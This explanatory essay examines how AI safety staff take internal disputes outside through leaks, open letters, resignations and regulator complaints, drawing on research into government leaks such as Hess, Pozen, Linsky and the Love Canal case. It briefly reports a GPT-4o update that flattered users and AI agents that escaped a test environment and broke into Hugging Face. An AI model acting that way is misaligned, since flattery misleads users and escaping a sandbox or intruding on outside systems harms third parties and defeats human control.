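# How safety staff use external publicity to influence decisions inside their own organisations

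## Who safety staff are and what it means to take a dispute outside

Safety staff are employees or officials whose job is to find, measure or reduce the dangers of AI systems. They advise on decisions but rarely make them, and they often lose arguments to the people who run the organisation. Some then take the dispute outside by speaking to reporters, regulators or independent experts, signing open letters, or resigning and publishing their reasons. Often they hope that outside attention will change the organisation's decision.

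A tester at a company that builds AI models might report, a week before a release, that the new model's safeguards fail too often, and advise the company to wait. If the executive in charge reads the report and releases the model on schedule, she can say nothing and start on the next model, appeal inside the company to a safety committee or a board member, resign with or without giving reasons, or call a reporter.

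Real cases are rarely this clear-cut. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's own account, describes a launch that comes close. In April 2025 OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind its chatbot ChatGPT. Automated tests looked good, and the few users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched anyway, saw within days that the model was flattering users and feeding their doubts and anger, and began to withdraw the update on 28 April. It later called the launch the wrong decision. However, the testers had given an impression rather than a formal objection, and none had explicitly named flattery as the problem. By OpenAI's account, it reversed the launch because of early usage and user feedback; no tester went to the press.

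### What safety staff do, and where

Some safety staff at a developer test models before release, and others watch what happens afterwards. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described platform safety teams that write the usage policies, monitor the models in use and act against users who break the rules. Others do research, as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni did until OpenAI dismissed them around the start of October 2026. Korbak studied whether people can detect trouble by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Wang helped lead a programme of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Balesni tested whether models pursue aims their makers did not intend. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter published after their dismissal, the three claimed that people in such jobs see risks before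 anyone else does.

Three developers come up repeatedly in these disputes. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit research organisation and later opened a for-profit subsidiary, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, makes the Claude models. Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory and makes the Gemini models. METR, an independent non-profit, is an outside evaluator, which means developers allow it to test their systems or examine their practices.

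Staff at government AI offices mostly test other organisations' models. The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, studies the risks of advanced models and tests some of them before release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and works on ways to measure their risks. Neither government set up its office with the power to stop a release. An official can therefore lose an argument first to the agency head or minister who decides what the office will publish or recommend, and then to the company, which may release the model anyway. People also move between government offices and AI companies. Wang, for example, led a team at the UK institute before she returned to OpenAI in 2025.

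In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents, programs that work with little human direction, had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR released a detailed report in late August, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Researchers at several companies began to question whether they could control the systems they were building, and participants in later disputes have repeatedly referred to the incident.

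### Who decides, and why advice can lose

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for models that could cause severe harm, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs before release. The group can recommend approval, further tests or stronger protections, but OpenAI's leadership can reject its recommendation and, as the company explained when it announced the policy, makes the final decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees that decision. A tester is therefore at least two steps away from anyone who can stop a launch.

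The policy also covers less than its name might suggest. OpenAI defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A chatbot that flatters its users falls well short of that. In April 2025, the separate safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, so the GPT-4o testers had no formal way to stop the release. OpenAI later promised to treat behavioural faults as grounds for blocking a release, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement.

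These arrangements are not settled. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the company was revising the framework. A day earlier, *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had in July disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, still included the two review bodies.

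Executives weigh safety staff's advice against other concerns. A *New York Times* report in The Irish Times listed several that bore on OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026: both were planning to sell shares to the public, both feared antitrust trouble if they agreed between themselves to slow down, and Chinese competitors stood to gain from any delay. Political scientists would call this bureaucratic politics, in which decisions come out of bargaining among people with different interests. Safety staff tend to argue from probabilities and partial tests, while those who favour release can cite dates and revenue. A rejected warning may still be wrong, because a tester knows one risk closely but the executive may know things about the safeguards or the alternatives that the tester does not.

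### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert O. Hirschman provided terms for the tester's choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). A member who sees an organisation getting worse can leave (exit) or try to repair it by complaint and argument (voice). Loyalty, the member's attachment to the organisation, makes exit less likely and gives the member's complaints time to work. Managers have more reason to listen to a critic who might leave, yet the members who would complain most effectively are often the first to go. Hirschman also saw that exit works differently when the harm is public. A researcher who quits over a danger to everyone still lives with that danger, unlike a customer who stops buying a bad brand of soap. Such a researcher chooses between voice from inside and voice from outside after leaving, and a public resignation combines exit with voice.

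### The routes outward

**Contact with outside experts** is the least public route, and for many safety staff it is part of the job. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements that give METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire access to selected models, code, data and staff, depending on the evaluation, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Anthropic told its employees to share information with METR except in categories such as model architectures (the internal designs of its systems), according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Hindustan Times carried as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

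When staff take a dispute to an outside expert, the expert may learn a great deal, but the public learns only what the expert is free to publish. The employer usually knows who is talking to the expert, and sometimes takes steps to ensure that it does. According to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, if an OpenAI employee approaches Apollo Research without prior approval, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI replied that the assessors may ask to speak to other staff. Even so, an employee cannot count on speaking to an evaluator confidentially this way.

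If the employee passes on non-public information without permission, the same conversation becomes a leak. OpenAI and the three researchers disagree about whether they did this. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which Korbak wrote that the company dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints a statement in which OpenAI's research leaders answered that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the decision had nothing to do with raising concerns. The company did not describe the breach in any detail.

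**An anonymous leak** usually goes to a reporter, who knows the source and withholds the name. In November 2026 the news site Axios published warnings about unreleased models from staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, citing more than two dozen sources. According to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*, several of the sources feared that executives would choose profit over safety. Readers of such a report learn what insiders believe but cannot judge how directly any one of them knows the facts. The employer learns that someone talked, may try to find out who, and can suspect the wrong person. Korbak and colleagues denied being the source of an earlier article about OpenAI's model designs and said it had damaged their work.

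**A complaint to a regulator** gives the details to an agency that can investigate. The public may hear nothing until the agency acts, if it ever does. Depending on the agency's rules, the complainant may be able to stay anonymous to the employer, and the law protects some complaints, but if the inquiry concerns a five-person team, the employer has few people to suspect. The complaint must also concern a rule that someone may have broken, and a release that a tester thinks is reckless can be legal. Whistleblowing is a broader term than any of these routes, and means reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger to anyone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation, with or without the press.

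**An open letter** makes a shared demand public. It seldom contains confidential facts. Its force comes from how many people sign and who they are, since a company can dismiss one critic more easily than several hundred. The employer can see who signed unless the organisers allow anonymous signatures. Korbak and colleagues reported that 394 OpenAI employees signed the 2026 petition Pacing the Frontier. In a post quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Wang put the total across the industry at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8 to 10 per cent of all employees at the leading laboratories.

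**Named criticism while employed** comes from an individual rather than a group, so both the public and the employer know which insider holds the opinion. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he saw a greater than 10 per cent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called on AI companies to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind posted a similar fear. These statements differed from leaks because none depended on disclosing a secret. Korbak, while still at OpenAI, wrote that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

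**A public resignation** is the most open route. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that researchers left both OpenAI and Anthropic with public warnings in February 2026. The case that drew the widest attention came on 8 or 9 September (accounts differ by a day), when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. The public learns who has left and the reasons they give, but not necessarily anything new about the company's systems. The employer can no longer fire the speaker, but the speaker loses access to the meetings and documents that made them worth hearing. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026), Coxon's departure differed from earlier ones because important staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning. The warning was already familiar inside the company,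 and one employee remarked in a group chat that Coxon had only made public what they had all been saying.

### Changing the employer, or changing the law

Some publicity is meant to change the employer's own decision by making senior decision-makers expect to lose standing with staff, customers, investors or lawmakers who blame them for it. The podcast host Rob Wiblin argues for this kind of pressure in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*. He says that events move too fast to wait for legislation, and that companies fear their own staff will conclude they work for the bad guys and leave. Wiblin is an advocate, and his claim that such pressure has a remarkable record is his own assessment. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which the former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin announced two days after Coxon's resignation, also aims to influence employers. It wants to help workers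 hold a company to its safety commitments.

Other publicity is meant to change the law or public opinion, and may have little to do with the employer's next decision. Pacing the Frontier asked the US government to pace AI development across the industry. A signatory could consistently want a rule that binds every company while thinking that their own should not slow down alone, because a rival would take its place.

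A single act can serve both purposes, whatever its author intended. After Coxon's post, AI workers urged their executives to pause development, while senators from both parties called for investigations and regulation. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) observed in *AISN #81* that public attention to AI risk surged in the same days, though they attributed part of the rise to chief executives who were by then calling for a slowdown themselves. The Axios report drew a similar pair of responses. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, quoted in International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, wanted the public to hear from the employees directly.

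## Why officials take internal disputes to the press

Government officials took internal arguments to reporters long before AI companies existed, and most of the research on why they do it comes from Washington.

### Bargaining inside government

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and responded with a naval blockade. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison (1969) explained the blockade in three ways: as the rational choice of a government that weighed its options like a single person and took the best one, as the product of large organisations following their routines, and as a bargain among the officials around President Kennedy. He thought the first explanation left out most of what had happened. He expanded the article into a book, *Essence of Decision*, in 1971.

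In his third account, which he called bureaucratic politics, Allison emphasised the games, power and manoeuvres of the leading players. The military chiefs wanted an air strike. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, and Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, argued for a blockade, and the president, who had first leaned towards a strike, came to agree with them. An official's view depended a good deal on his job. His influence depended on his authority, his control of information, his skill and whether the others thought him influential. Allison also stressed the "action channel", the regular route to a decision, because it largely settles in advance who takes part. An official outside that channel may have the best evidence and still have no say. Safety staff who can only send a recommendation to their superiors are close to that position.

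*Rethinking Allison's Models* (Bendor and Hammond, 1992) concluded that all three of Allison's models needed substantial reformulation. In *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a review of the revised edition of Allison's book, the historian Barton Bernstein held that the book neither explained the crisis nor cleared up some of the first edition's conceptual problems. A reader can accept both criticisms and still keep Allison's more modest claim that officials with different jobs want different things and some of them lose.

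Morton Halperin, who had worked in the Pentagon and on the White House's national security staff, treats many decisions as shaky compromises between rival groups in *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (Brookings, 1974), even when they look from outside like a coordinated plan. The losing side can hope to reopen such a compromise, and the press is one way to do it. According to Richard Kielbowicz's history of leaks, *The Role of News Leaks in Governance* (2006), Halperin noticed that presidents learn from newspapers about issues that have got stuck lower down in their own bureaucracies. Halperin also described how aides search the papers before a press conference for stories that reporters are likely to ask the president about. An official who cannot get a matter onto the president's desk can plant a story, and the aides will then bring the matter to the president.

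Officials could also make arguments to the press that they could not make at work. A magazine article from the Nixon years, *The Bureaucrat's Ten Commandments*, described a convention that national security had nothing to do with votes. Officials thought it bad form to discuss domestic politics with one another, and discussed it only with friends and, off the record, with reporters.

E. E. Schattschneider had already given a more general reason in *The Semisovereign People* (1960). He compared politics to a street fight with a crowd around it. The crowd is much stronger than either fighter, so the result depends on whether it joins in and on whose side. The weaker fighter therefore has good reason to call for help, while the stronger one wants the crowd to stay out. Schattschneider called the set of people involved the scope of conflict, and argued that controlling it is the most important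 strategy in politics.

The tester whose warning an executive has rejected has at most one vote inside the company, and probably none. Once the story is public, customers, lawmakers and colleagues in other departments may all have a view, and some of them have power over the executive that she lacks. But Schattschneider did not claim that involving more people always helps the losing side. A tester who wanted a two-week delay may start an argument about whether the company should exist, because newcomers bring their own interests and the people who started the dispute tend to lose control of it.

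### What an official can gain from a story

Sigal (1973), in *Bureaucratic Objectives and Tactical Uses of the Press*, observed that most news passes routinely from government press offices to reporters, but some comes from officials who disclose it on their own initiative and without specific permission. Foreign observers were astonished at how much detail American newspapers revealed about the inner workings of government. Sigal attributed this mainly to need, because getting something done in Washington took more use of the press than it did in London. He thought bolder reporters and looser laws explained less of it.

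That comparison is a reason to be careful about applying the theory to a company. Congress, the president and dozens of federal agencies share power over decisions, so someone outside a dispute can nearly always act on a press story about it. A chief executive with a friendly board may have fewer such outsiders to fear.

Officials use stories for several purposes, and Kielbowicz collected examples of each, some of them from Sigal's other work and from Halperin.

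The simplest reason is to reach a superior. John Kenneth Galbraith, Kennedy's ambassador to India, said he found it easier to influence the president through the *Washington Post*'s correspondent in New Delhi than through the State Department. In the early years of the Vietnam War, American officials in Saigon found that Washington was more likely to notice some of their assessments in an influential newspaper than in a cable. In both cases the officials had a proper channel, but it worked badly. A report has to pass through several people, who may not want to forward bad news, and it competes with everything else the superior has to read. This is probably the most important reason for safety staff, because their findings are often technical and unwelcome, and they often work several levels below the person who decides.

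An official may also want to alert allies who do not know that a decision is coming. The Air Force once leaked American plans for changes in NATO to stir up opposition in Europe. In another case, the State Department was willing to hand some of its duties to the CIA, and someone leaked the plan so that Congress would block it. The leaker had lost the argument inside his own department, or expected to, and turned to a body that could reverse the decision.

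Officials sometimes talk to the press to test reaction to a proposal. In 1953 John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, told reporters about a possible boundary settlement in Korea on condition that they did not name him. Congress reacted badly, and the White House issued a denial that Dulles himself had drafted. Such trial balloons suit people who have a proposal and can drop it if it fails, but a tester who wants to stop a release seldom has a proposal to try out.

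Officials sometimes go to the press to block a policy. Kielbowicz calls disclosures that undermine a policy "crippling leaks" and attributes them to rivalry between agencies, disagreements between the executive and Congress, and tension between political appointees and the civil servants under them. General Maxwell Taylor recalled that news of a plan to withdraw American troops from abroad raised enough foreign opposition to defeat it. To block a policy, the story needs to appear before the decision is made, while opponents can still prevent it.

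A story can also publicly commit a chief to a position. President Johnson wanted the State Department to stop pushing so hard for the multilateral force, a proposed NATO fleet with nuclear weapons and crews from several countries. He wrote an internal memo and then leaked it to the *New York Times*. Few people would have seen the memo, but opponents of the fleet on both sides of the Atlantic could cite the article as proof of what the president wanted. Halperin called such a story a hunting licence for subordinates who share the chief's goal. Johnson committed himself, but a subordinate can try to commit a chief by publicising a promise or a private leaning so that going back on it becomes embarrassing, though a chief who dislikes being pressured this way can deny the story.

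None of this works if the reader misunderstands the message. During the Cuban missile crisis, the columnist Walter Lippmann suggested that America could give up its missiles in Turkey if the Soviet Union took its own out of Cuba. Moscow knew that Lippmann was close to the administration and mistook his column for an authorised offer. Stephen Hess, who wrote a well-known study of government press offices, doubted that leaks were a sensible way for officials to communicate with one another, because people disagreed too much about who had leaked, why, and who the message was for.

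### Six kinds of leak

In *The Government/Press Connection* (1984), Hess sorted leaks by motive. The law professor David Pozen sets out this scheme in *The Leaky Leviathan* (2013), an article on why the American government puts up with leaks, and says many later writers have followed it. The examples below, apart from the first, come from Kielbowicz.

| Type | What the leaker wants | Example |
|---|---|---|
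| Ego | To feel important | An aide (invented here) describes a private meeting mainly to show that he was in it |
| Goodwill | To earn a reporter's favour | President Johnson gave a seemingly minor story to a reporter who was new to covering him; it ended up shaking the stock market |
| Policy | To help, hurt or change a plan | Army officers sought support in Congress against a transfer of resources to NASA |
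| Animus | To settle a grudge or embarrass someone | Nancy Reagan told a columnist that the White House chief of staff had failed to protect her husband in the Iran-Contra scandal |
| Trial balloon | To see how people react | President Carter's staff floated a boycott of the 1980 Olympics and polled opinion on it |
| Whistleblower | To reveal an abuse | Mark Felt of the FBI guided the *Washington Post*'s reporting on Watergate |

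The whistleblower leak is the only type that Hess said usually comes from career staff rather than political appointees. It is the obvious category for a safety official who has found that a company hid a test result or broke a commitment. Most safety disputes are less clear. A tester may think that a release is legal but too risky, and if she tells a reporter so to delay it, this counts as a policy leak in Hess's scheme. Pozen notes that many lower-level officials outside national security do much the same, to influence their agency's decisions rather than to expose wrongdoing. The legal scholar Amanda Leiter calls this soft whistleblowing.

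The distinction matters in practice because a tester who believes she is blowing the whistle may look to her employer like someone who lost an argument and would not accept it. The employer may even attribute the leak to ego or animus. Hess warned that the categories overlap and that one leaker can have several motives; a safety researcher, for example, can be right about a danger and also angry with the manager who ignored her.

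### Why leaders condemn leaks and put up with them

American prosecutors hardly ever charge people for leaking to the press, although presidents regularly denounce leaks and the law would allow charges against almost anyone who deliberately gives classified information to a reporter. Pozen counted roughly a dozen criminal cases since Congress passed the Espionage Act in 1917, eight of them under President Obama. Even among leaks that intelligence agencies had referred to the Justice Department or that officials had documented publicly, fewer than 0.3 per cent led to an indictment. Milder penalties were rare too. Pozen asked a dozen agencies for their records, and of those that had answered, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the departments of Energy, State and the Treasury could find no administrative penalty for a suspected leak to the media.

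The usual explanation for why few leakers are punished is that they are hard to catch and that a trial would expose more secrets. Pozen accepts both points but thinks they explain too little, because governments have passed up tools that would make enforcement easier. The Justice Department limits its own power to demand testimony from journalists, and Pozen found no sign that any president or attorney general had considered loosening those limits. In 2000, President Clinton vetoed a bill that would have made it a crime to knowingly disclose any classified information. Agencies can also discipline employees without a jury or much publicity, but most seldom do.

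Pozen concludes that leaders tolerate leaks partly because they need them. The White House often wants to tell the public something without officially saying it, and journalists call an authorised disclosure of this kind a plant. William Daley, Obama's former chief of staff, said, "I'm all for leaking when it's organized." Pozen's example is the CIA's drone strikes in Yemen, which unnamed officials explained to reporters even though the strikes were classified. If the president had approved those conversations, the administration could defend the strikes and mention that Yemen had consented, without answering further questions or embarrassing the Yemeni government.

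Plants work only if unauthorised leaks also occur. If prosecutors shut down every real leak, readers would assume that any remaining anonymous story had come from the White House. Pozen coined the word "pleaks" for the many disclosures that are neither fully authorised nor clearly forbidden. Tolerating leaks also helps information move between agencies that would otherwise keep it to themselves, and it makes Congress and the press less hostile to official secrecy. Leaders still condemn leaks in public because the threat of punishment, even if rarely carried out, keeps most employees cautious.

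Senior officials do much better under this arrangement than junior ones. According to Pozen, the rule in practice is that junior officials must not disclose anything, while senior officials must not disclose anything that seriously harms the country or the president's agenda. Senior officials learn roughly where that line is by watching how the White House reacts. They also have some control over whether an investigation starts, since in many agencies a complaint to the Justice Department goes through the general counsel's office and is unlikely to go further if the counsel's superiors object. A cabinet member who annoys the White House may lose invitations to meetings. Junior analysts don't get those invitations, so an agency that wants to punish one has to use formal discipline or the courts.

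Reporters will usually take a senior official's word, but a junior expert they don't know may have to hand over documents to be taken seriously. At least one court ruling suggests that prosecutors have an easier case against a leaker who passed on documents than against one who only spoke.

Samuel Loring Morison's case shows how unevenly leaks can be punished. Morison, a civilian analyst for naval intelligence, gave three classified photographs of a Soviet ship to *Jane's Defence Weekly*, a British magazine. A jury convicted him in 1985 and he received a two-year sentence. *U.S. Government Secrecy and the Current Crackdown on Leaks* (Nelson, 2002) reports that Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan later told President Clinton it was remarkable that only Morison had been convicted of something so routine. Clinton pardoned him in 2001. Morison is an awkward example for safety staff, however, because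 he worked part time for the magazine and prosecutors argued that he wanted a full-time job there.

Pozen's theory fits the pattern of enforcement well, but he acknowledges that he cannot show directly what officials were thinking. He interviewed about two dozen current and former officials, most of them lawyers and nearly all on condition of anonymity. He thinks some of his arguments may apply to other institutions. The part about rank seems more likely to apply to AI companies than the part about leniency. Company executives also brief reporters when it suits them, but a company without civil service rules can dismiss a researcher more easily than an agency can dismiss an analyst.

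### Who leaks, and the reasons they give

Senior officials in Washington have long had a reputation for leaking. The best-known figures on leaking come from a survey that Martin Linsky of Harvard led in the mid-1980s and published in *Impact* (1986). Forty-two per cent of respondents said they had at least once "felt it appropriate to leak" information to the press. Linsky read this as an admission of leaking, and thought the true figure was higher.

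People often generalise the survey's result too far. TIME magazine described the respondents as almost 500 White House officials and members of Congress. Kielbowicz gives 483 senior officials who had served in executive agencies, Congress and independent commissions from the Johnson years to the Reagan years. Pozen, citing the survey's own description of its method, says it went to hundreds of executive officials at the level of assistant secretary or above and to only a few members of Congress. Half of those approached replied. The survey therefore covered people near the top of government, not the engineers, inspectors and analysts who most resemble AI safety staff. It cannot confirm the joke either, because Linsky did not ask the people at the bottom. He also did not ask specifically about classified information.

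The reasons for leaking chosen in Linsky's survey included countering false or misleading information (78 per cent), gaining attention for an issue or policy option (73 per cent), sending a message to another branch of government (about a third) and informing other officials of something under consideration (30 per cent). Accounts of the question differ. Kielbowicz writes that respondents had used leaks for these purposes, while Pozen writes that Linsky asked why it would be appropriate to leak. If only 42 per cent had ever leaked, 73 per cent of the whole group cannot have leaked to gain attention. The percentages therefore either cover only the leakers, roughly 200 people, or reflect which reasons officials consider acceptable.

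In *Which government officials leak unauthorized information to the press in Washington?*, Kara Alaimo (2016) interviewed political appointees and civil servants who had worked in public affairs at the US Treasury under Presidents George W. Bush and Obama, along with reporters who often dealt with them. Presidents tend to blame civil servants for leaks, while journalists tend to say that appointees leak more. Alaimo found that both groups gave out unauthorised information that did not serve the president's interests at about the same rate.

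This is some evidence against the idea that career staff keep quiet while appointees talk. It is less useful for understanding experts, because everyone she interviewed on the government side had a job that involved talking to the press. Hess thought that most bureaucrats focused on their own agencies, knew how to manoeuvre inside them, and saw journalists as a risk with little to gain. Unlike a Treasury press officer, a model tester probably doesn't already have contacts among reporters.

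Both studies depend on leakers' own accounts, and few leakers tell an interviewer that they acted out of vanity. Hess guessed that ego was the most common cause. *The Problem of Leaks*, an internal CIA paper from 1986, listed influencing policy and informing the public among the motives, but also revenge, excitement and the wish to feel important. The CIA had its own reasons to think badly of leakers, so its list is no more neutral than their accounts. Both kinds of source indicate that many officials leak to affect a decision, but nobody knows how many do so mainly for that reason.

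The examples are also limited because scholars can study only the leaks they hear about. Sigal tried to count leaks on the front pages of the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, using two weeks from each of five years between 1949 and 1969. He included a story only if later articles, memoirs, histories or people's recollections indicated that it came from a leak, and found that 2.3 per cent of national and foreign stories qualified. This method misses leaks whose sources stayed secret. It also favours dramatic cases and successful ones, since people who enjoy describing in a memoir how they outwitted a rival are more likely to remember the times it worked, and a call to a reporter that changed nothing leaves historians little evidence. Other stories are wrongly attributed to leaks, because a good reporter can assemble a story from public documents and scattered conversations, which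 angry officials then mistake for the work of a leaker.

Even a famous leak can be hard to classify when accounts of the leaker's motive differ. Felt kept his role in Watergate secret for about thirty years. Kielbowicz presents him as turning to the press because his superior, the acting director of the FBI, was obstructing the investigation and had burned documents. The journalist Max Holland argued in *Leak* (2012) that Felt was chiefly trying to discredit the acting director and get the director's job for himself.

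## How press coverage changes a senior decision

Suppose the tester whose advice the executive rejected now calls a reporter. A story can delay the release only if someone with authority learns of it, feels obliged to respond, and concludes that going ahead is now a worse choice than it was before.

For Linsky's *Impact*, a Harvard team surveyed officials about leaks and also studied six episodes in which press coverage may have affected federal policy. Robert Sherrill, a longtime Washington reporter, praised the case studies but harshly criticised the book in a review for the Columbia Journalism Review (1986). Several examples below come from his retelling.

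### From the story to the decision

First, a reporter has to find the dispute worth writing about. Linsky conceded that officials in trade, agriculture, economics and human services saw few reporters and often had to seek one out to get coverage. A technical test report may be just as hard to place. News organisations also sometimes agree to requests to hold a story back. In 1975 several withheld the news that an American ship had recovered part of a Soviet submarine, until the columnist Jack Anderson ignored the request and published it. *Leakology*, an article on leaks that a naval officer published in the US Naval Institute's *Proceedings* in 1977, recounts the episode.

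Press coverage tends to move an issue up to more senior people. Walter Pincus of the *Washington Post* found money for the neutron bomb, a nuclear weapon meant to kill people while leaving buildings standing, deep in an appropriations bill. President Carter, who had just taken office after promising to reduce the number of nuclear weapons, had never heard of it. After Pincus's story, he had to take a position. In a company, the press office might ask the chief executive's staff how to answer a reporter, which would bring a product manager's decision to someone who had not known about it. This fails if the story is vague enough for the press office to answer with a stock phrase. It also achieves little if the chief executive made the original decision, because the only appeal left is to the board.

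The coverage then creates a deadline, because reporters, lawmakers and employees ask what the organisation will do and begin to treat silence as an answer. Without the story, the executive could have left the tester's memo unread until after the release. But the pressure can fade if a bigger story comes along or the organisation announces a review with no end date, and the release may happen before anyone insists on a reply.

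Press coverage also draws other people into the decision. In the neutron bomb case, supporters and opponents of nuclear weapons fought for months, and European politicians criticised Carter while refusing to share responsibility for deploying the bomb. In a company, the newcomers might be board members, investors, lawmakers or other staff and, as Schattschneider warned, they may not take the tester's side. Their involvement also reduces the tester's influence on the result. In his review of *Impact*, the journalist Jonathan Alter describes a friend's theory that too many people and institutions clash in Washington for any one reporter to claim much credit for a decision. Alter thinks his friend is at least partly wrong, but admits that this is hard to prove.

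Press coverage may change the consequences of each option for the decision-maker, even if the facts have not changed. The Social Security Administration was trying to remove people who it believed were wrongly claiming disability benefits, worth about $2 billion. Kirkus Reviews' notice of *How the Press Affects Federal Policymaking* (1986), a volume of case studies, recounts that television then reported the agency had summarily denied benefits to a war hero. The potential savings were the same, but continuing now meant defending that case and others like it. The agency suspended its benefit reviews. Sherrill complained that most of the press had virtually ignored the claimants who really were cheating.

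An executive may also fear blame that never comes. Protess, Cook and colleagues (1987), in *The impact of investigative reporting on public opinion and policymaking*, ran a field experiment on news reports about toxic waste and found limited effects on the general public. An executive who knows this might wait for bad coverage to pass.

Finally, the decision-maker confirms the plan, changes it or commits to it more firmly. Changing it can also draw criticism. Carter first said he would defer production of the neutron bomb and then, in Sherrill's account, cancelled it. Some editorial writers who had been horrified by the weapon now called him weak.

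### What Linsky's evidence supports

More than 96 per cent of the senior officials in Linsky's survey said that the press had an impact on federal policy, and over half considered the impact substantial. Sherrill criticised the survey for relying on the memories of people who had often spent their careers hiding the truth, and on their willingness to admit being influenced. The officials readily said that the press affected others but were reluctant to say so of themselves. Henry Kissinger told Linsky that it had shaped his decisions from time to time, but he could not recall an example.

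The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often coverage changed a policy, but better evidence of how powerful officials believed the press to be. That belief matters because an official who holds it may change a decision before any story appears. About seven in ten officials also used general or specialist news media to learn about their own policy area, and 85 per cent used the general media to find out what the rest of the government was doing.

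According to the Kirkus review of *Impact* (1986), Linsky's main conclusion was that, with relatively few exceptions, press attention can speed up a decision or otherwise affect how officials reach it, but does not change its substance. This is a more modest effect than the survey might suggest. Besides the neutron bomb and the disability reviews, his cases were the resignation of Vice President Spiro Agnew, the reorganisation of the Post Office, the tax exemption of Bob Jones University and the relocation of families from Love Canal, a neighbourhood built around a chemical dump.

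Those cases have two limits as evidence about safety staff. The Harvard team chose major news events, so the collection leaves out disputes that reached the newspapers but changed nothing. The publicity also did not always come from someone who had lost an argument. In the Post Office case, President Nixon's postmaster general ran the campaign himself, with help from a supposedly grassroots group that large corporations led and mostly paid for. The group's chief field lobbyist said newspapers would publish anything it wanted.

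### Love Canal

The Love Canal case is the closest of the six to an AI safety dispute, because it depended on a leaked and unfinished safety finding. The Hooker Chemical Company had buried about 20,000 tons of waste in an old canal in Niagara Falls, New York. In 1978 the state bought the two rows of houses nearest the canal and told about 700 other families they were in no imminent danger. Retro Report's documentary *Love Canal* follows the two years in which many of those families fought to leave. Lois Gibbs, who organised them, quickly learned how much they needed the press.

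In the spring of 1980, a preliminary study for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suggested that residents might have an unusual amount of chromosome damage. Officials hoped to double-check the findings before releasing them, according to Time's *The Neighborhood of Fear*, but someone leaked the report to residents and the press. Allan Mazur, who wrote a book about the affair, told Retro Report that the agency was "in a panic" because it knew the study would reach the newspapers. An EPA team rushed to Niagara Falls, borrowed the homeowners' building and called in the participants one by one to give them their results.

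The EPA announced the findings on 17 May. Furious residents then held two of its officials in the building for about five hours. On 21 May Carter, who was running for re-election, declared an emergency so that the state and federal governments could move the families out temporarily. Time put the number of families at 710 and the possible cost at more than $30 million.

The leak turned a question about the quality of a study into a presidential decision that the government had to make in days instead of months. When the EPA (1980) announced the relocation, its deputy administrator, Barbara Blum, acknowledged that the agency would not ordinarily move families until it had documented the health effects and an independent review had confirmed them. She called the existing studies suggestive enough to justify moving people while the research continued. She also used the announcement to argue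 for Superfund, a proposed law that would pay for cleaning up waste sites.

The leak sped up a decision that the EPA might have reached anyway, which appears to fit Linsky's general finding. But speeding up a decision can also change its substance when better evidence is on the way. A later study found that Love Canal residents had no higher rate of chromosome abnormalities than the rest of Niagara County. If the EPA had waited for that result, it would have lost one of its main reasons for acting when it did.

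Time's *Another look at Love Canal* reported that a panel under Lewis Thomas, the chancellor of a New York cancer centre, criticised the chromosome study because it had no control group and no independent scientists had reviewed it before its release. This criticism does not prove that the families should have stayed. Some later studies indicated higher rates of birth defects and certain cancers among former residents, although researchers have not established a direct link between the leaking canal and serious disease.

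No one can separate the leak's effect from the effects of two years of protest, the detained officials and the coming election. Retro Report does not name the leaker, who may not have wanted an evacuation. A tester who leaks a preliminary result takes a similar risk, because she may get the decision she wanted and later learn that the result was wrong.

### Agencies under sudden scrutiny

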